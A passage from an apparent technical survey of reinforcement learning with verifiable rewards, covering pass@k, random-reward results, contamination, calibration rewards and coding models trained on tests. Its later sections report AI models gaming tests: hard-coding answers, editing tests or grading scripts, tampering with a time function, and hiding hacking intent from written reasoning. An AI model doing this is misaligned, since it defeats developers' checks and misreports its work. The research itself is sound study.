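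Training results followed roughly the same curve. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

A model can also lose the ability to solve a problem at all, as in the example with A and B. On a problem as hard as B, most groups of eight give GRPO no training signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights. Plyusov and colleagues isolated this effect using mazes with only one accepted path each, so there were no alternative solutions to lose, and pass@k still fell during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports losses mainly on problems that the base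 model rarely solves. In an idealised model of training, the policy can converge on a wrong approach before ever sampling the right one.

A model's answers to its training problems become noticeably uniform. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) shows that an outsider can tell which prompts a model trained on just by sampling answers and measuring how similar they are.

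### Keeping rare solutions

F-GRPO reduces the weight of problems that the model already solves often. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$\left(1-\frac{X}{N}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $X$ is the number of right answers and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, a group with one right answer in eight and a group with seven have equal weight. F-GRPO multiplies the first by 0.94 and the second by 0.35, so easy problems do less to reshape the model. It needs no extra samples.

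With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3, about the same as GRPO with groups four times as large and only level with the base model's 70.5. On three tests outside mathematics, F-GRPO scored 63.3 at $k=256$, compared with 55.9 for GRPO and 70.7 for the base model. A competing method, DS-GRPO, kept more of the rare solutions and scored 73.8 in mathematics and 68.3 outside it, but its pass@1 was slightly lower. Combining the F-GRPO weight with CISPO, the algorithm Mistral used for Leanstral, gave a score of 76.8 in mathematics.

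Several of these trained models beat the base model at 256 attempts, including the one trained with plain GRPO and groups of two, so base models do not always win at large $k$. However, the base model's pass@1 of 10.9 is very low, and if some of its failures came from badly formatted answers, the comparison overstates how much ability training added.

The evidence on the KL penalty conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, while Plyusov and colleagues found that adding it to GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 72.0. The teams used different training data and settings, so neither result reliably predicts the penalty's effect in another training run.

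Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates can't improve pass@256. If one of eight sampled answers is right, a success rate of 1/8 already gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. This slightly overstates the case, because one lucky success is also compatible with a true rate of 1%, which gives a pass@256 of 0.92. Further training on such problems can at best raise pass@1, and it soon stops doing even that. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

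So they tried training only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. Such an update can't reinforce a right answer, but it can make wrong ones less likely (GRPO's group comparison would produce no update from these problems). Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. During ordinary training, too, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. This is the best evidence that a fall in average pass@k doesn't prove a model learned nothing new, because the average falls whenever losses outweigh gains.

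### Better steps and new solutions

Recent studies of small models mostly support the view that RLVR strengthens existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The study attributes much of the gain from short training to better formatting. However, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when answers were scored leniently on format.

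Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed Ai2's OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted mistakes in worked solutions and tested whether the model's internal activity revealed them, but found no clear improvement during training. They conclude that the ability was there from the start. However, pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues saw it fall. The starting 94.5% shows that the model could solve nearly all the problems before training, but it doesn't explain the 2.4-point gain.

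GSM8K is easy enough that a base model will solve almost any problem in it given enough attempts. Repeated sampling works less well on long problems because every step has to be right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. The chance of a complete solution is $0.7^{30}$, or about 1 in 44,000, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 0.6%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the long problem on 21% of attempts.

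No individual step in this example is new, so one could call the change sharpening. But the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before in any realistic number of attempts, and most people would call that a new ability. The two camps disagree partly about this choice of words. Pass@k can show what a model solves within a given number of attempts, but not whether a new combination of old steps counts as new reasoning.

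### Rewarding random and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, came at the question from the other side. If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, perhaps the reward hardly needs to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and changed only the reward:

- The ordinary reward went to right answers.
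- The format reward went to any response with something in the answer box.
- The incorrect reward went only to answers that matched a wrong label, which the team took from the model's own most common answers.
- The random reward was a coin toss.

The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives its gains in percentage points.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
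| Wrong answers | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format only | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced on MATH-500. The model can't have learned any mathematics from the coin tosses. Many of the rewarded answers happened to be right, but that doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO compares answers within a group and right answers were just as likely to be penalised as rewarded.

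The effect mostly vanished in other model families. Ai2's OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models barely improved or got worse when the reward carried no information. On AIME 2025, which was written after all the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, whose score changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points with the other rewards.

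### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

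The shift to code can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of answer, it would have added about 10 points, less than half of the gain from random rewards. But in a direct test of the habit, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of both Llama models the team tried. When the team rewarded format only in answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

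With correct rewards, however, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell, while accuracy on answers without code improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real from the correct answers.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can raise the baseline by 15 points, so the baseline is not a good measure of what the model could do before training. Even meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise this study and several others on such grounds. They argue that a claim about better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained model when the untrained model has a few examples in its prompt.

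### Clipping as a source of signal

Random rewards shouldn't push the model in any direction on average, so something else must favour its existing habits. Shao and colleagues suggest the clipping in GRPO. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% within a batch, clipping removes the effect of further rewards for that token but not of penalties, so random rewards lower its probability on average. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, they raise it.

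Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give two numerical examples in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with a probability of 50% is pushed down if it rises above 60% and up if it falls below 40%, so it stays roughly where it was. A token at 85% would have to rise above 102% to be pushed down, which is impossible, so only the upward push remains. Tokens that were already very likely therefore become even more likely.

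When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved performance reliably, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance. Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause of the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is and provides no useful information about which answers are good. *Checking the Checkers* cites findings that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and that random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family.

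### Benchmarks in the training data

Wu and colleagues' simpler explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
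| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the same truncated MATH-500 problems, often without seeing the question itself. Its pretraining data almost certainly included many of these problems with their solutions, so random rewards might have helped it recall answers rather than work them out.

To test this, the team used random numbers to generate new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, and trained the model on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, which eventually surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

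The evidence for contamination is strong, but Wu and colleagues go too far in treating it as nearly the whole explanation. Long calculations are a narrow test, and their reward gave partial credit for close answers, unlike the rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling answers alone. But when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised types of problem and ways to solve them as well as particular answers.

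Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies Qwen's internal layers and favours the view that misleading rewards activate stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect also depends on the starting model and the prompt. When a version of OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping.

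The random-reward results make a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5 model poor evidence that a new reward taught it anything. A developer needs to show that the reward beats a random one, preferably on new problems and in more than one model family. The results don't show that correct rewards are useless, since these clearly beat random ones on AIME 2025 and in other models. Shao and colleagues became more cautious over time. In their original summary, they left it to future work to explain how RLVR brought out reasoning learned in pretraining. In the February 2026 version, they warn that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

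Contamination also affects the repeated-sampling experiments, most of which used Qwen2.5 models. A model that has memorised a solution may recall it once in a few hundred attempts, which would inflate the base model's pass@k on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Memorisation can't easily explain the base model's lead of about 9% on Minerva, where Qwen could complete almost none of the problems, or the similar crossover in Llama.

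## Guessing and confidence under right-or-wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages a model to guess. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, an answer earns $p$ on average. "I don't know" always earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average.

GRPO's group comparison has the same effect. Suppose seven of eight responses to a question are "I don't know" and the eighth is a guess. If the guess is wrong, all eight responses earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38. Because a wrong guess never scores lower than "I don't know", lucky guesses make guessing more common. The effect is weak when lucky guesses are rare, as they were for the small search agents trained on exact match.

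Guessing does little harm when something reliable checks the result. AlphaProof could try any number of bad proof steps because Lean rejected them. A person asking about a drug dose usually has no such check. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, similarly argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful in programming.

### Why language models hallucinate

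Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, persist because of right-or-wrong scoring. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining. A model that can generate text can also classify statements, by treating a statement as true if it gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, the share of false statements a model generates is at least about twice its error rate when classifying a balanced set of true and false statements. Birthdays, unlike spelling, have no pattern that a model can learn, so it can't recognise a true birthday it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear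 exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This bound applies to models that closely match the probabilities in their training data. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers have little incentive to teach this. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including MATH, IFEval and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under that scoring, a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

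They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then earns an average of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

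Benchmarks influence training indirectly, since a developer can train on one score and report another. The link is much more direct in RLVR because the right-or-wrong score is itself the reward. Returning to human rankings would not obviously help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

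### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model whether to answer at one particular threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to state how likely each answer was to be right. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence $q$, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

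$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared error is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as the chance of rain. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

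The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
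| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest 10% guess earns 0.01 on average, so RLCR still makes guessing slightly better than giving up. But it discourages the model from presenting the guess as certain, so a user can ignore answers whose stated confidence is too low for the task.

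Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score, another common choice, subtracts $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At $p=0.3$ this is about −0.31, so the model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. This holds for any $p$ below about 0.65.

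Damani and colleagues compared the logarithmic and Brier scores on a guessing game with five options, where the model could give an invalid answer if it was unsure. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. This did not happen on real questions, where accuracy with the logarithmic score was only slightly lower than with the Brier score.

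### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO, once on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and once on 15,000 mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The team removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training examples to make the model uncertain.

The main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, the team sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The RLVR model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the team also tried a stronger alternative, training a second model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

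| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
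| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR and second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the training domain. In other domains, accuracy rose slightly after HotpotQA training and fell slightly after mathematics training. Calibration in those domains was still poor, since an error of 0.21 means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average.

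Damani and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RLVR harms calibration holds only outside the training domain. Within it, RLVR's calibration error fell. The RLVR model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.37, is the share of questions it got wrong, and this error fell as accuracy rose.

A model could also get a low calibration error by always stating its average accuracy, which would not help a user judge any particular answer. To rule this out, the team measured how often a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the figure was 50% for RLVR, no better than chance, and 69% for RLCR.

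The RLCR prompt also asked the model to analyse its own uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Taking them away from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

RLCR also worked on models other than Qwen2.5, which matters because even random rewards can improve Qwen2.5. With OLMo 2, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 for RLCR and 0.38 for RLVR. The difference was smaller with Qwen3-8B, at 0.23 and 0.36. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

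Two simpler rewards did worse. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were perfectly calibrated but useless. They also tried a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA. However, they told this model never to say "I don't know" during testing, so the result doesn't show whether it had learned when to say it.

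### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer with a confidence of 40% leaves out the other possibilities. Sampling again may not reveal them, because training on right-or-wrong rewards tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, March 2026) extended RLCR to train a model to give several different answers in one response, each with its own probability. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model answered tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) and bronchitis (30%).

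If the model gives $K$ answers, with $c_i$ equal to 1 when answer $i$ is right and $q_i$ its stated probability, the reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2.$$

This is the ordinary RLCR reward when the model gives one answer. When it gives three, it does best by listing the three most likely answers and stating their true probabilities.

The team trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared these with three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. They tested both models on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses (DDXPlus), a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks (MBPP).

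| Test | Method | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens per set | Calibration error of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | One response | 0.77 | 43% | 510 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | Three samples | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | One response | 0.27 | 19% | 622 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | Three samples | 0.89 | 27% | 518 | 0.53 |
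| MBPP | One response | 1.38 | 48% | 251 | 0.37 |

Training for several answers produced more right ones on all three tests and used less than half as many tokens. However, it made the first answer in the list less accurate on DDXPlus, which matters if a user reads only that one.

Calibration got worse on HotpotQA. The probabilities the model gave its three answers tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The reward penalises this, but training did not correct it. Puri and colleagues suggest that the model was too strongly biased towards making the probabilities add up to 100% and did not explore alternatives enough.

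### How much current models guess

The benchmark AA-Omniscience measures guessing on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a 50% confidence threshold.

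In autumn 2026, the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54, although its figures imply that it answered only about 59% of questions correctly.

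When the benchmark came out, too, a model that knew more didn't necessarily guess less. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported in *AA-Omniscience* that GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, with a rate of 26%. Haiku had a slightly better net score. The newer version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

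A widely used ranking now gives models some credit for a low hallucination rate, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the weight in the company's main index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to a low hallucination rate.

These comparisons don't show that right-or-wrong rewards caused the differences, because the models also differ in pretraining data, size and preference training. A wrong answer may also be a mistaken belief rather than a guess. Damani and colleagues' experiments are much better evidence about the reward, because they trained the same starting model on the same questions. The hallucination rate can also change quickly within one family of models, falling by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial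 Analysis Intelligence Index*. That drop alone doesn't show what Google changed in training.

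## Coding models trained on tests

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Olmo 3 learned partly from rewards for code that passed tests. A program usually has to pass every test to earn the reward. But tests cover only some of what a program should do, and a model with access to the tests can interfere with them.

### From single functions to whole repositories

The code runs in a sandbox, usually a container with its own files and a time limit, so that a crash or an endless loop does no damage outside it. In the simplest tasks, the model writes one function. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list:

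```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 5, 8]) == 8
assert second_largest([4, 9]) == 4
```

The function passes all three tests and earns a reward of 1. But it returns 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`, when the right answer is 3. None of the tests contains a repeated number, so code with this error earns full reward every time.

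Harder tasks require the model to repair real software. A typical task pairs a bug report from GitHub with a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns, and then submits its changes as a patch. The training system applies the patch and runs hidden tests, which come from the change that originally fixed the bug. The patched code must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking any that already passed.

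Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-72B this way. They started with 21,336 GitHub tasks and kept 7,249, removing those with unclear descriptions, very large fixes or tests that gave different results when repeated. The model first learned to imitate 6,548 of its own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning with DAPO followed, with ten attempts per task. An attempt of $n$ steps earned

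$$R = \text{pass} - \max\left(0,\ \frac{n-L}{T-L}\right),$$

where "pass" is 1 or 0, $L$ is the length at which the penalty starts and $T$ is the maximum number of steps. A successful repair that used every step therefore earned 0.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of human-screened repair tasks.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 | 31.0 |
| After imitation | 20.5 | 43.0 |
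| After reinforcement learning | 39.0 | 58.4 |

After training, a single attempt succeeded more often than ten attempts had before. The original model's main problem was badly formatted commands, so some of that gain came from learning to use the tools. But after the imitation stage had dealt with formatting, reinforcement learning still raised pass@10 by 15 points. Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained ones only with tens or hundreds of attempts, so this result does not contradict theirs.

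### Tests that reject correct repairs

The hidden tests were written for one fix, and they can fail a different fix that is just as good. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for such tests in SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of repair tasks. Two AI models checked each test against the bug report. When either flagged a possible problem, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the report, and the team ran the tests on it.

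Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One bug report asked for a warning about an outdated feature without giving the wording, but the test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test, so GRPO rewarded the model for guessing the wording. The 55% may be somewhat high, since two team members who checked 45 suspect test conditions without seeing the verdicts both agreed about only 33.

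In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that the starting model never solved had a faulty test of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When a model fails a task every time, a faulty test is therefore a more likely explanation than the task's difficulty. Removing the tasks that the model never solves saves compute but doesn't correct the reward, because GRPO already learns almost nothing from them. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do affect training, and a filter based on success rates keeps them.

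Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets were similarly difficult.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

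Auditing the tasks added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The differences are small, and on each benchmark the results of individual runs on audited and original tasks overlapped. But when each run's gains were averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones.

The extra tests in the last row were meant to catch the opposite error, wrong patches that pass. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong, usually because they broke something the tests didn't cover. The extra tests caught about a quarter of these patches, but adding them didn't detectably change the benchmark scores. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores can't show whether the model learned to write fewer of them.

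### Hacks in training and evaluation

The faulty `second_largest` function looks like an honest mistake. A model can also pass its tests without trying to solve the task:

- It can special-case the tests, with lines such as `if numbers == [1, 2, 3]: return 2`.
- It can edit the tests or the program that runs them.
- It can exit early, before any test runs. A careless verifier may count a program that ends without an error as a pass.
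- In a repository, it can search the project's history or the internet for the original fix.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw hacks like these during training in 2025. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3-mini, which had access to both the code and the tests, learned to rewrite grading scripts and override verification functions. Under stronger optimisation pressure, the model kept hacking but learned to keep its intent out of its written reasoning.

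Finished models also cheat in evaluations. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that o3 had altered the computer's time function to trick a scoring program. Hacks also get into training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared 873 repairs from a public training set, all of which had passed their tests, with the original fixes. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the repairs wrong. One skipped the case that the test checked, and another recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a prewritten table.

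In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) published figures from its own training environments. The team reviewed the full record of each attempt for suspicious behaviour. About 60% of all attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
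| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Attempts that involved tampering succeeded less often than average. The team had already secured the environments against some hacks, and models may also tamper mostly when they are struggling. Attempts that retrieved the solution clearly succeeded more often, so training would be most likely to reinforce this behaviour. With monitoring and better-quality tasks, the share of benchmark tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%.

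Faulty tests reject honest solutions and also seem to lead models to hack. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files they could edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents clearly hacked in about 1% of attempts. The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid outputs, and on these the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts.

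### ImpossibleBench

Deciding whether a suspicious program is a hack usually takes judgement. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making the tests contradict the task, so any program that follows the specification must fail. For `second_largest`, they might change the first expected answer from 2 to 3. In another version, they would keep the original test and add one that expects 3 for the same list, so no ordinary function could pass both. They made both versions of 349 repository tasks and 103 shorter problems, and told the models to prioritise the specification and not to change the tests.

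GPT-5 passed 76% of repository tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9% of the shorter problems. The table gives pass rates on repository tasks with directly conflicting tests, where every pass counts as cheating.

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with an option to stop and report the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller fall |
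| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case GPT-5 returned an object that compared as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected answers. Other programs counted the test's calls and changed their output on the second one.

All these models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of the instructions is more likely to hold for newer models. On the shorter problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% when the prompt asked it to follow the specification "and pass all tests", and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The model could not obey both parts of the first prompt, so it is a little harsh to call every pass under that prompt cheating. The 54% in the table is harder to excuse, but it doesn't show that training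 on tests caused the behaviour, because Zhong and colleagues studied only finished models.

### How a few examples can seed hacking

Khalifa and colleagues tracked reward hacking during training. In their Countdown-Code environment, the model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The team also checked the arithmetic against the original problem, without using the result in training, so they could measure exactly how often the model hacked.

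The team first trained eight ordinary models with GRPO, and only two learned to hack. For the other six, they added a common preliminary stage, fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but these included some in which o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The cheating solutions made up 1.2% of the data, about 190 examples.

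The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and over 96% in the final evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test so that it returned "true". Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation but barely hacked, so a few bad examples do not affect every model equally.

Fine-tuning alone did not cause the change. When the team removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. Other remedies were less reliable. A strict instruction not to modify the tests suppressed hacking but reduced honest success to zero. Lowering the reward for detected hacks worked better and also reduced the hard-coding that had spread to ordinary programming problems.

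A developer could prevent this particular hack by making the test file read-only. More generally, developers often select training examples by whether they pass the tests, and this filter can't remove examples that passed by cheating.

### Training on leaky tests

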